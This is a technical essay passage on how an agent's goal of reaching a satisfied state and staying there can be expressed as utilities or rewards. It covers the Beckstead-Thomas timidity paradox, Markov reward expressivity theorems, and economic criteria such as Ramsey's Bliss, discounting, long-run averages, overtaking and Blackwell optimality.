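Limits on value also create problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

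Anyone who stops before the final ticket must at some point turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Anyone who accepts the final ticket is reckless, meaning that for any sure prize and any chance, however small, they would prefer that chance of winning some large enough finite prize. The only alternative is to deny that preferences are transitive. Under expected utility, an agent is timid if the utility of finite prizes has an upper limit and reckless if it has none.

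Recklessness leads back to Pascal's wager. A reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite span to a hundred sure years. Forever is better than that span, so the agent also prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of forever to the hundred years. If the value of finite spans grows without limit, the agent therefore reaches this result even without giving forever an infinite value.

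Timidity also leads to odd choices. Suppose a coin flip gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and you can raise the prize on heads to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years are already close enough to the limit on their value, you should refuse. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible and doubt that extra happy years have limited value, though they cite Bernard Williams for a classic statement of the view that the value is limited. Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism", and *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines two arguments for accepting it.

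*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) gives a reason to prefer the limit. Its character Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payment, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. A stranger offers to swap Lin's ticket for $100 plus a ticket to a separate game with the same rules. Lin pays $50 to travel to the stranger, learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has won $16, and goes home without trading. Lin would have refused after any other result too, because every possible prize is finite, and so was certain to end up $50 poorer than by staying at home.

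The same would happen to an agent that values satisfied steps the way Lin values dollars, even if no prize lasted forever. Surreal utilities don't help, because no surreal number can represent the ticket's value. The ticket is worth more than every finite sum, but because it always pays a finite amount, it is worth less than any prize that is itself worth more than every finite sum.

Russell and Isaacs trace the fault to a principle that Lin violates. If one option is at least as good as another in each of a list of cases that covers every possibility, it should be at least as good overall, even if the list is infinite. Infinite value alone doesn't violate this principle. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents preferences without continuity by lists of *bounded* numbers, compared by their first entries, with later entries used only to break ties.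 The pair (probability of forever, expected value of 1 − 0.99ⁿ for finite spans) is such a list. Each entry is the average of its values in the separate cases, so the pair satisfies the principle, and an agent that uses it would not make Lin's journey. It would still give up a million sure steps for any nonzero chance of forever, however small, and it might put off acting for as long as waiting improved that chance.

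## Whether the goal can be paid out as a reward at each step

The utilities considered so far apply to whole histories, but reinforcement learning gives the agent a numerical reward at each step. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

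As we saw, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy if rewards can depend on the whole past. It is harder to tell whether a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, can express a persistence goal. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that an agent could hardly learn a separate reward for each.

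### Acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must choose rewards that lead Bob, a learning agent, to carry it out. In the simplest case, Alice divides Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and the world is an MDP with finitely many states. A reward function expresses the task if, from the starting state, every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and every unacceptable policy has a lower value. The looser test from earlier requires only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one.

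Abel and colleagues prove that for some worlds and tasks, no Markov reward function does this. In the "steady-state" type of failure, the task depends on what Bob would do in a state that never arises. Suppose the greenhouse starts at the right temperature and stays there whatever Bob does. Alice accepts only the policy "wait when it is right, open the windows when it is hot". The unacceptable policy "always wait" produces the same history (right, wait, right, wait, and so on), so it gets the same rewards and has the same value.

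In "entailment" failures, the values of some policies constrain the values of others. Suppose that day and night alternate, and that Bob either heats or ventilates in each. Alice wants him to do one by day and the other by night, and doesn't mind which. Bob's actions don't affect which state comes next, so the value of a policy is a part earned by day plus a part earned by night. With the daytime action written first,

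V(heat, ventilate) + V(ventilate, heat) = V(heat, heat) + V(ventilate, ventilate).

The two policies on the left therefore can't both be better than the two on the right.

A persistence goal avoids the steady-state problem because it never distinguishes between policies that produce the same histories. It also passes the looser test if Alice can choose the discount factor γ. A policy is acceptable if it is certain to reach the satisfied state and stay there. Under any other policy, there is some chance that unsatisfied steps keep recurring forever, so the expected long-run share of satisfied steps is below 1. Since there are finitely many policies, a reward of 1 for each satisfied step, with γ close enough to 1, gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

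How close γ must be to 1 depends on the world. Abel and colleagues show that Alice may be able to express a task in each of several worlds separately, but not with one reward function for all of them. For a single known world, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in tiny worlds, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

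### From finite histories to endless ones

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences between outcomes instead of policies. Their outcomes are finite histories, and the preferences range over gambles between them. To compare two policies that run forever, they compare the gambles over histories that the policies produce in their first n steps. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, for every n from some N on, π₁'s gamble is at least as good as π₂'s. Before N, the preference may switch between the two policies many times.

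They compare rewards in the same way. After n steps, a policy has the expected total

Vₙ = E[r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + (γ₁γ₂ ⋯ γₙ₋₁)rₙ],

where rᵢ and γᵢ are the reward and the discount factor of step i. One policy is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high from some N on. The discount factor may differ from one kind of step to another. If it is always 1, the total is a plain sum, and if it is always some fixed number below 1, the total is an ordinary discounted sum. A factor of 0 cuts off everything that follows, like the end of a game.

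The goal of reaching a satisfied state and staying in it forever can't be used directly as a preference between finite histories, because no finite history settles whether the goal will be met. We have to find a preference between finite histories that yields the goal when extended to infinite histories.

### The fifth axiom

Write t·h for the history that consists of step t followed by h, and t·A for the gamble A with t placed in front of each of its histories. Besides the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Bowling and colleagues require *temporal γ-indifference*. For all gambles A and B and every step t,

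1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

In effect, placing t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between a coin toss that gives t·A or B and one that gives t·B or A. Step t is equally likely under both tosses, and they differ only in whether it delays A or B.

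Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function u, with expected values ranking the gambles, such that the empty history ε has u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some reward r(t) that depends only on the step. One direction of the proof is short. Put the history h for A and ε for B in the axiom, and define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. The axiom then becomes

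u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t)),

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation. The preferences determine the discount factor along with the reward, so a designer who has settled the preferences has no freedom left to choose γ.

### Counting satisfied steps

Suppose one finite history is better than another if it has more satisfied steps. Let u(h) be the number of satisfied steps in h. For any h, placing a satisfied step in front adds 1 to u(h), and placing an unsatisfied step in front adds 0. The equation therefore holds with r(S) = 1, r(N) = 0 and γ = 1, so a Markov reward expresses this preference.

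Combined with the bridge, counting satisfied steps ranks every endless history that meets the persistence goal above every one that does not. A success has only finitely many lapses, say L. A failure has infinitely many, so at some step its lapses exceed L, and from then on the success has the higher count of satisfied steps. We saw earlier that no continuous utility can separate successes from failures in this way. Counting can, because the bridge compares running totals and never gives an endless history a single number.

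The count also differs between successes that the plain goal treats as equal, since SSSS… stays one step ahead of NSSS… forever. After n steps (for n of at least 10), the expected number of satisfied steps is 0.99(n − 10) for the "careful" repair and 0.90n for the "quick" one, so "careful" is ahead once n exceeds 110.

### Ending up satisfied

To treat all successes as equal, we might prefer one finite history to another if only the first one's latest state is satisfied. The persistence goal has the same form as the bridge, because it requires the latest state to be satisfied at every step from some point on. Any success would then be better than any failure, and all successes would tie.

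No Markov reward of the kind in the theorem expresses this preference. Let u be b for histories that end satisfied, a for histories that end unsatisfied, and 0 for the empty history, with b > a. Placing a step t in front of a non-empty history doesn't change how it ends, so the equation requires

b = r(t) + γ(t)b and a = r(t) + γ(t)a.

Subtracting the second from the first gives b − a = γ(t)(b − a), so γ(t) = 1 and r(t) = 0. A one-step history is t followed by ε, so by the equation its utility is r(t) + γ(t) × 0 = 0. But the one-step histories S and N have utilities b and a, so a = b = 0, which contradicts b > a.

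One might blame the empty history, which never matters when we compare policies after the same number of steps. The same contradiction arises without it. The preference makes NS as good as SS, and SN only as good as NN. If Markov rewards are to reproduce these ties, then, writing d for γ(S) − γ(N), we need

r(N) = (1 + d)r(S) and r(S) = (1 − d)r(N).

Together these give r(S) = (1 − d²)r(S), so either d = 0 or r(S) = 0. Either way, r(S) = r(N), so the rewards no longer favour S over N.

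The harm done by an unsatisfied step depends on the step before it. If the greenhouse was at the right temperature, a cold step turns a history that ends well into one that ends badly. If it was already cold, another cold step changes nothing. A reward that depends only on the current state must be the same in both cases. The total reward then depends on the time spent in each state, regardless of which state comes last. Such a reward can rank SSSN above NNNS, as the count does, but it can't express a general preference for ending well.

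### Rewards for arriving and leaving

That conclusion depends on what a step contains. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) let the reward depend on the states both before and after an action. They place increasingly strict conditions on preferences. The weakest, *memorylessness*, is that the past does not affect how the agent ranks futures from its current state. It leads to the same equation as in Bowling and colleagues, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, even one above 1. *Additivity* fixes the multiplier at 1, which gives a plain sum of rewards.

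The strictest condition, *path-obliviousness*, suits activities in which only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where the way one performs counts. They prove that preferences of this kind have the utility

u(h) = φ(last state) − φ(first state)

for some function φ of states. Let φ be 1 for satisfied states and 0 for others. The agent then receives 1 whenever it arrives in a satisfied state from an unsatisfied one, −1 whenever it makes the opposite move, and 0 otherwise. If the greenhouse starts cold, the running total is 1 whenever the latest state is satisfied and 0 whenever it is not.

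This is the preference that no reward on single states could express. The penalty for leaving also removes the marathon runner's incentive to slip back and improve again. The method works only for comparisons from a fixed starting state, because the total reward measures change from that state. A greenhouse that stays at the right temperature throughout scores 0, and so does one that stays cold throughout.

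Bowling and colleagues allow for a similar remedy, in which the designer adds a record of the past to the states that the reward depends on. This also resolves the entailment failures, because once the state includes what Bob did by day, his reward at night can depend on it.

### How much depends on the bridge

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho describe the "from some N on" rule as one natural view, among several, of what it means to prefer a policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead take the limit of a history's utility as the history gets longer, and assume that the limit exists. For persistence goals, it often doesn't. If we count satisfied steps, the totals for SSSS… and SNSNSN… both grow without limit, so the limit can't rank them, although the first has the higher total from the second step on. If we use the rewards for arriving and leaving, the total for SNSNSN…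 switches between two values forever.

Comparing sequences by their latest state also leaves some pairs unranked. SNSNSN… and NSNSNS… are each ahead at alternate steps, so neither is at least as good as the other. This matters little here, since neither sequence stays satisfied forever.

Gambles cause more trouble for rewards given at each step. A third repair, "patchy", leaves the greenhouse unsatisfied at step n with probability 1/n, independently of its other lapses. These probabilities add up to infinity, so lapses are certain to go on forever, and the chance of meeting the persistence goal is 0. Yet after step 100 the latest state is more likely to be satisfied under "patchy" than under "careful", where that chance never rises above 0.99. "Patchy" eventually has fewer expected lapses too, because their number grows only like the logarithm of n, whereas the 1% chance that "careful" fails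 adds one expected lapse every hundred steps.

Both rewards therefore express the persistence goal when each policy leads to a single certain history, but not when policies lead to gambles. They favour being satisfied almost all the time, which "patchy" achieves with certainty. Someone who wants contentment might well accept that, but someone who wants to give up smoking for good would not.

In 2019, Silviu Pitis proposed a set of axioms for rewards that treats endless histories differently. According to Bowling and colleagues, he argued that no fixed discount factor can capture every preference we might consider rational, and he let the factor vary with the state and action.

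### What other languages for goals can express

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways to write down a goal, including temporal logic, average rewards and reward machines, which give rewards a finite memory. One way can express another if, in every finite world, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. These policies may choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

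One of their examples is a simple persistence goal. The agent starts in a satisfied state, and at each step it can stay or leave. If it leaves, it can never return. Let π₀ be the policy that always stays, and πₐ the policy that leaves with probability α at each step. For any α above 0, the agent is certain to leave eventually. Under the persistence goal, π₀ therefore ranks first and all the other policies tie for last.

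Temporal logic produces this ranking, because the probability of never leaving is 1 for π₀ and 0 for the rest. So does the average reward, if each satisfied step pays 1. Discounted Markov rewards can't produce it. With 1 for each satisfied step, the value of πₐ is

1/(1 − γ(1 − α)).

For γ = 0.9, this is 10 when α = 0 and about 9.91 when α = 0.001, so a policy that is certain to fail scores almost as well as one that is certain to succeed. Other reward functions don't help, because a small change in α changes a discounted value only slightly. If all policies with α above 0 had the same value, π₀ would therefore have that value too. Subramani and colleagues prove the same for reward machines.

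This is consistent with the earlier result that a γ close to 1 is enough. In that case Bob had finitely many policies, so there was a gap in value between the worst acceptable policy and the best unacceptable one. If policies can be random, the value of a failing policy can be arbitrarily close to that of a successful one. The best policy is still π₀, and an agent that finds it will stay. But Subramani and colleagues care about the whole ranking because training often stops short of the best policy, and in this world a policy with slightly less value than the best can fail completely.

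| Language | Value of a policy | Can it rank π₀ first and the rest equal last? | Can it favour an earlier start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | No | Yes |
| Reward machine | The same, with a finite memory | No | Yes |
| Average reward | Long-run mean reward per step | Yes | No |
| Temporal logic | Probability that a formula holds | Yes | Yes, but certain histories get only two grades |
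| Any function of endless histories | Its expected value | Yes | Yes |

The last row can express everything the rows above it can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise such general functions in practice. They conclude that no language is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2023 that Markov rewards can't express some *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does, according to Subramani and colleagues. An example would be to keep the greenhouse at 20 °C while always remaining able to switch the boiler off. Abel and Ho mention research by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on agents that track a running total and can therefore pursue goals such as keeping that total within a given range. This resembles holding a temperature, except that the agent keeps an accumulated quantity in range rather than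 the state at each moment.

### Goals that the axioms exclude

The theorem identifies which goals Markov rewards can express, but critics can object that it does so by excluding legitimate goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals, without asking them to abandon rewards.

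The plain persistence goal obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but a common variant of it does not. Suppose someone requires at least a 0.95 chance of lasting satisfaction and, subject to that, wants it to begin as early as possible. They choose the careful repair, because the quick one has only a 0.90 chance. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. On heads, the greenhouse will be right from the start and forever. On tails, the chosen repair goes ahead. The overall chance of success is now 0.995 with the careful repair and 0.95 with the quick one. Both meet the requirement, and the quick repair starts satisfaction sooner, so the person switches to it. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that the same thing happens generally in constrained decision problems, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above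 some level.

Someone who is content with a 0.95 chance of success and doesn't prefer a higher one also violates independence. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of histories, however complicated, can represent such a threshold. If certain success is better than certain failure, its utility must be higher. A mixture of the two, such as a 0.95 chance of success, then has an expected utility strictly between them, so it can't be as good as certain success.

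Bowling and colleagues' theorem assumes that all goals can be expressed rationally. They reply to evidence of human irrationality that although people's choices often violate the axioms, this doesn't show that their goals do. This reply is less convincing for the 0.95 threshold, which is part of the goal itself. A better defence of independence is that the person wants to change their choice once the coin lands tails. They chose the quick repair, but now that it has a 0.90 chance of success they would rather have the careful one, even though the toss gave them no information about either repair.

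Some exclusions are easier to avoid, because adding memory to the state removes them. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1, and dislikes variation in its total. If the dislike is strong enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. No reward that ignores the first result can make this the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom, and adding the first result to the state solves it. Memory doesn't remove the 0.95 threshold's conflict with independence, so anyone who keeps that threshold must give up maximising expected utility.

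## Adding up satisfaction over endless time

If an agent adds up its satisfied steps, every history that meets the persistence goal has an infinite total, however late satisfaction begins, so the totals can't rank the two boiler repairs. Economists faced the same problem when they asked how to weigh the enjoyment of infinitely many generations, and their answers apply here if we replace generations with steps.

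### Ramsey's Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He supposed that enjoyment has a highest obtainable rate, which he called Bliss, or B. A nation might reach Bliss once it has enough capital, or it might only get closer and closer. Instead of adding up enjoyment, Ramsey added up the shortfall from Bliss and looked for the plan that makes this sum smallest. In steps rather than continuous time, the sum is

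D(h) = (B − u₀) + (B − u₁) + (B − u₂) + …,

where uₜ is the enjoyment at step t.

Let B be 1, and let enjoyment be 1 at satisfied steps and 0 at others, so that D(h) is the number of unsatisfied steps. It is 0 for SSSS…, 10 for a greenhouse that is wrong for the first 10 steps and right from then on, and infinite for any history whose lapses never stop. The sum is finite exactly when the history meets the persistence goal. Ramsey concluded that a nation must reach Bliss or approach it indefinitely, since nothing else keeps the total shortfall finite. He called this "infinitely more desirable than any other course of action". His criterion is an early formal version of our goal, with an added preference for fewer unsatisfied steps.

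When enjoyment comes in degrees, the sum can be finite even if the nation never reaches Bliss. For example, if the shortfall halves at each step, the sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the shortfall runs 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the nation still gets as close to Bliss as we like, but the sum is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits the economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty with observing in 1962 that Ramsey's sum need not converge.

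The criterion also determines how fast to approach Bliss. John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a short argument for the answer. Suppose a nation saves £z a year. If it saves £1 less this year, it reaches every later stage 1/z of a year later, which costs it (B − present enjoyment)/z. At the best rate of saving, this cost equals the enjoyment from spending one more pound, so

z × (enjoyment from one more pound) = B − present enjoyment.

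In Ramsey's example, a family earns £500 a year and Bliss gives an enjoyment of 8. Spending £200 gives an enjoyment of 3, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60 to that. The family should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would sweep the savings away, and he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had neglected. Without that assumption, the criterion can't choose between the quick repair and the careful one. The quick repair has a 0.10 chance of an infinite shortfall and the careful one has a 0.01 chance, so both have an infinite expected shortfall.

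### Discounting

The most common way to get finite values is to discount. The economist Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, writes the discounted sum in a normalised form:

V(h) = (1 − γ)(u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ gives permanent satisfaction a value of 1, whatever γ is. The quick repair is then worth 0.90. The careful repair is worth 0.99γ¹⁰, because satisfaction starts ten steps late. It is the better choice only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.90/0.99, so γ must exceed about 0.9905. With γ = 0.99, the quick repair is worth more, at 0.900 compared with 0.895. If the careful repair took a million steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999999. For any fixed γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the quick repair the better choice.

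To see why the quick repair can win, suppose that the world ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The last step is then step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so V is the probability that the state is satisfied when the world ends. With γ = 0.99, there is almost a 10% chance that the world ends during the careful repair. The possibility that the world will end is also the standard defence of discounting. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted everyone's happiness to count equally whenever they live, allowed that the future is less certain than the present. But under this supposition the world is certain to end eventually, so no satisfaction lasts forever, and the agent no longer has the goal of staying satisfied forever.

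Ramsey thought discounting without such a risk was "ethically indefensible", but he also worked out its effects. He imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Families whose discount rate is below the rate of interest save until they reach Bliss, while the others run down their capital and end at bare subsistence. An agent that discounts may therefore never reach a satisfied state that it could have reached and kept, because the sacrifice needed now outweighs the discounted value of the future satisfaction. A constant discount rate does, however, keep the agent's plans consistent over time.

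### The long-run average

The average-reward rule values a history at

A(h) = lim (u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)/n as n → ∞.

The expected averages are 0.90 for the quick repair and 0.99 for the careful one. The difference would be the same if the careful repair took a million steps, because a finite delay does not affect the limit. Nakamura notes that whenever the average exists, it equals the limit of the normalised discounted value as γ approaches 1, a result that goes back to Georg Frobenius in 1880. For the careful repair, the discounted value is 0.99γ¹⁰, which approaches 0.99.

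Neither the average nor the plain persistence goal penalises delay, but they differ on histories that fail the goal. A history with lapses at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails because the lapses never stop, yet its average is 1, the same as SSSS…. The history SNSNSN… has an average of ½, so an agent that maximises the average would choose this endless alternation over a 0.49 chance of lasting satisfaction, even though the alternation is certain to fail the persistence goal.

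Some histories have no long-run average. If one satisfied step is followed by two unsatisfied ones, then four satisfied, eight unsatisfied, and so on, the share of satisfied steps swings between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever. Nakamura studies ways to extend the average to such cases and finds that several are consistent with the same basic principles. Every history that reaches the satisfied state and stays there has an average of 1, so the choice of extension matters only for histories that fail to do so.

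### Overtaking

In 1965, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing running totals without asking whether they converge, and David Gale and other economists developed the idea. In its strict form, history x is better than history y if, for some T,

x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ > y₀ + y₁ + … + yₙ for every n > T.

Bowling and colleagues connect finite and endless histories in nearly this way. As we saw, the careful repair has the higher expected total once more than 110 steps have passed. A delay of d steps postpones that lead to step 11d, so a delay of a million steps postpones it to step 11 million, but the careful repair always gets ahead eventually. If the two repairs were equally reliable, the quick one would win because it starts sooner.

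However, some pairs of histories have no ranking. Take SNNSSNNS… and NSSNNSSN…, each repeating its first four steps. The first history's lead runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so neither overtakes the other. This can happen only when both histories are failures. Two successes have the same record from some step on, so the lead between them eventually stays constant, and any success overtakes any failure, as already shown. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, discusses Arthur Veinott's remedy, which is to average the lead over time. In this example the lead averages 0, so the two histories tie.

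In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) turns overtaking into a theory of infinite numbers. He lets the whole sequence of running totals stand for a number instead of looking for a limit. SSSS… has the totals 1, 2, 3, …, which stand for an infinite number ω. NSSS… has the totals 0, 1, 2, …, which stand for ω − 1. The careful repair is worth 0.99ω − 9.9, the same as with surreal numbers. Here, though, the value comes from adding up steps rather than from stipulating what forever is worth.

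In these terms, a history meets the persistence goal exactly when its total falls short of ω by a finite number. The history with lapses at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on falls short by roughly log₂ ω, which is infinite but so small compared with ω that an average would not show it.

For pairs like SNNSSNNS… and NSSNNSSN…, which total is larger depends on an arbitrary choice of which sets of steps count as decisive. Ord shows that if we accept only the comparisons that hold under every such choice, we get exactly the overtaking ranking, including the pairs it leaves unranked.

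### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is the best policy (or ties for best) for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The careful repair is Blackwell optimal because it is the best policy for every γ above 0.9905. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) calls such a cutoff the Blackwell threshold. For any γ above it, every policy that is best under discounting is also Blackwell optimal.

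In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy always exists. The value of a policy that depends only on the current state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The values of two such policies therefore either are equal at every γ or cross finitely many times, and after the last crossing one policy stays better. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that this divides the discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The two repairs give two segments, which meet at γ = 0.9905.

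Near γ = 1, we can write the discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ, as

- quick: 0.90/(1 − γ)
- careful: 0.99/(1 − γ) − 9.9 + (terms that vanish as γ → 1).

The first term contains the average reward and grows without limit, so it decides the comparison. The −9.9 is the reward lost to the delay. Blackwell optimality thus compares averages first and uses timing only to break ties. This makes it more selective than the average alone, but it shares the average's flaw of preferring endless alternation to a 0.49 chance of success.

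The same trade-off arises in training language models to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to reward shorter answers. According to the paper, if γ is too low, training can favour a policy that answers quickly but succeeds less often. A Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest answers among the policies with the highest success rate.

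The practical difficulty is finding the threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues report that in a world with n states, 1/(1 − γ) may have to be of the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a billion for 90 states. As γ approaches 1, the number of iterations that one standard algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and the resources some methods need to learn an unknown world grow with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

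### What no rule can do

Each of these rules lacks some desirable property, and a series of theorems about two conditions shows that some such loss is unavoidable. *Finite anonymity* requires that rearranging finitely many steps make a history neither better nor worse, so that no time counts for more than another. *Strong Pareto* requires that a history become better if one step improves and none gets worse.

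Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) showed that a continuous utility satisfying strong Pareto can't treat all times equally, so it must be impatient. With continuity defined as before, if such a utility also satisfied finite anonymity, it would give NSSS…, SNSS…, SSNS… and so on the same value, because they are rearrangements of one another. These sequences converge to SSSS… as the lapse moves later, so by continuity SSSS… would have that value too. But strong Pareto requires SSSS… to have a higher value.

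In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without requiring continuity, no real-valued function satisfies both conditions. This holds even if each step is either satisfied or unsatisfied, with nothing in between. One proof goes as follows.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let h(p) be the history that is satisfied at step i exactly when qᵢ < p. Let h⁺(p) be the same history with one of its lapses removed.
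2. By strong Pareto, h⁺(p) has a higher value than h(p), which leaves a gap between the two values.
3. If p′ is larger than p, then h(p′) is satisfied at infinitely many steps where h(p) is not. After we swap two steps of h⁺(p) if necessary, h(p′) is satisfied wherever h⁺(p) is, and at other steps besides. So h(p′) has a higher value than h⁺(p).
4. The gaps for different values of p therefore don't overlap, and each contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

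Complete rankings without numbers exist if we accept the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many choices at once without a rule. But Zame (2007) proved in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. In a correction with the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen showed that the paper's first theorem is wrong but its other results, which form its core, hold.

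Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from a weaker condition, which only requires a ranking to count improvements that occur at infinitely many steps. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) recounts his proof that any such ranking yields a "non-Ramsey" collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, meaning that every infinite set has one infinite subset inside the collection and another outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires the axiom of choice. Therefore no explicit rule can fill all the gaps that overtaking leaves, and an agent can't compute with such a ranking because nobody can write it down.

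### What a persistence goal needs

All these theorems assume that certain improvements must make the outcome better, but many of those improvements don't affect whether the persistence goal is met. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, survey how much strong Pareto must be weakened before a real-valued function becomes possible. The table combines their survey with the behaviour of the indicator utility. In each row, no step gets worse.

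| Steps at which an improvement must count | Can a real-valued function also satisfy finite anonymity? | Does the indicator count it, with only S and N? |
|---|---|---|
| Any single step | No | No |
| Steps whose share doesn't shrink to zero | No | No |
| Steps whose share tends to 1 | Only if there are finitely many levels of satisfaction | No |
| All but finitely many steps | Only if no series of levels is endless in both directions | Yes |
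| Every step | Only if no series of levels is endless in both directions | Yes |

The fourth row is Dubey and Laguzzi's new result. The function they construct first compares how many steps two histories spend at the lowest level, then at the next lowest, and so on. If only N and S occur, this gives Ramsey's ranking, which ranks histories by their number of unsatisfied steps and treats all histories with infinitely many as equal.

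The indicator depends only on whether the number of lapses is finite, so it satisfies finite anonymity and stays the same even under infinite rearrangements. It also ranks every pair of histories by an explicit rule. The theorems don't rule it out because its value doesn't change after finitely many improvements, or after infinitely many that still leave infinitely many lapses.

We can even add a preference for fewer lapses. Let L be the number of unsatisfied steps, and let

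V(h) = 1 − ε + ε/(1 + L) if L is finite, and V(h) = 0 otherwise,

where ε is a small positive number. This utility treats all times equally and counts every improvement to a success. It doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra, because all the histories h(p) in the proof have infinitely many lapses and so tie at 0. The quick repair is worth 0.90 and the careful one 0.99 − 0.9ε, so the careful repair wins if ε is below 0.1. If ε is below 1/11, it wins however long it takes, which no fixed discount factor can achieve.

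The escape depends on treating satisfaction as all or nothing. If satisfaction can take any value between 0 and 1, its levels include a series that is endless in both directions. In that case, no real-valued function can both treat all times equally and rank one life above another whenever the first is better at every moment. Someone who wants satisfaction to stay above some threshold can still use the indicator if they don't care how far above the threshold it is. Someone who wants as much satisfaction as possible at every moment has to give up equal treatment of times, a ranking by real numbers, or the principle that a life better at every moment is better overall.

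## Building a reward whose best policies reach the state and stay

A designer who trains an agent by reward usually has to choose the rewards before knowing exactly how the world responds to the agent's actions. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider translations from goal to reward that may use the states, the actions and which states are satisfied, but not the transition probabilities. Such a translation is *optimality-preserving* if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the goal. For a persistence goal, the best policies are those most likely to reach the satisfied state and stay there.

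The reward may still give some of these policies, such as those that succeed sooner, a higher value than others. But one choice of reward has to work for every set of probabilities. We saw that a discount factor close enough to 1 works in a known world with finitely many policies. A designer who doesn't know the world can't tell how close to 1 the discount factor has to be.

### Discounting

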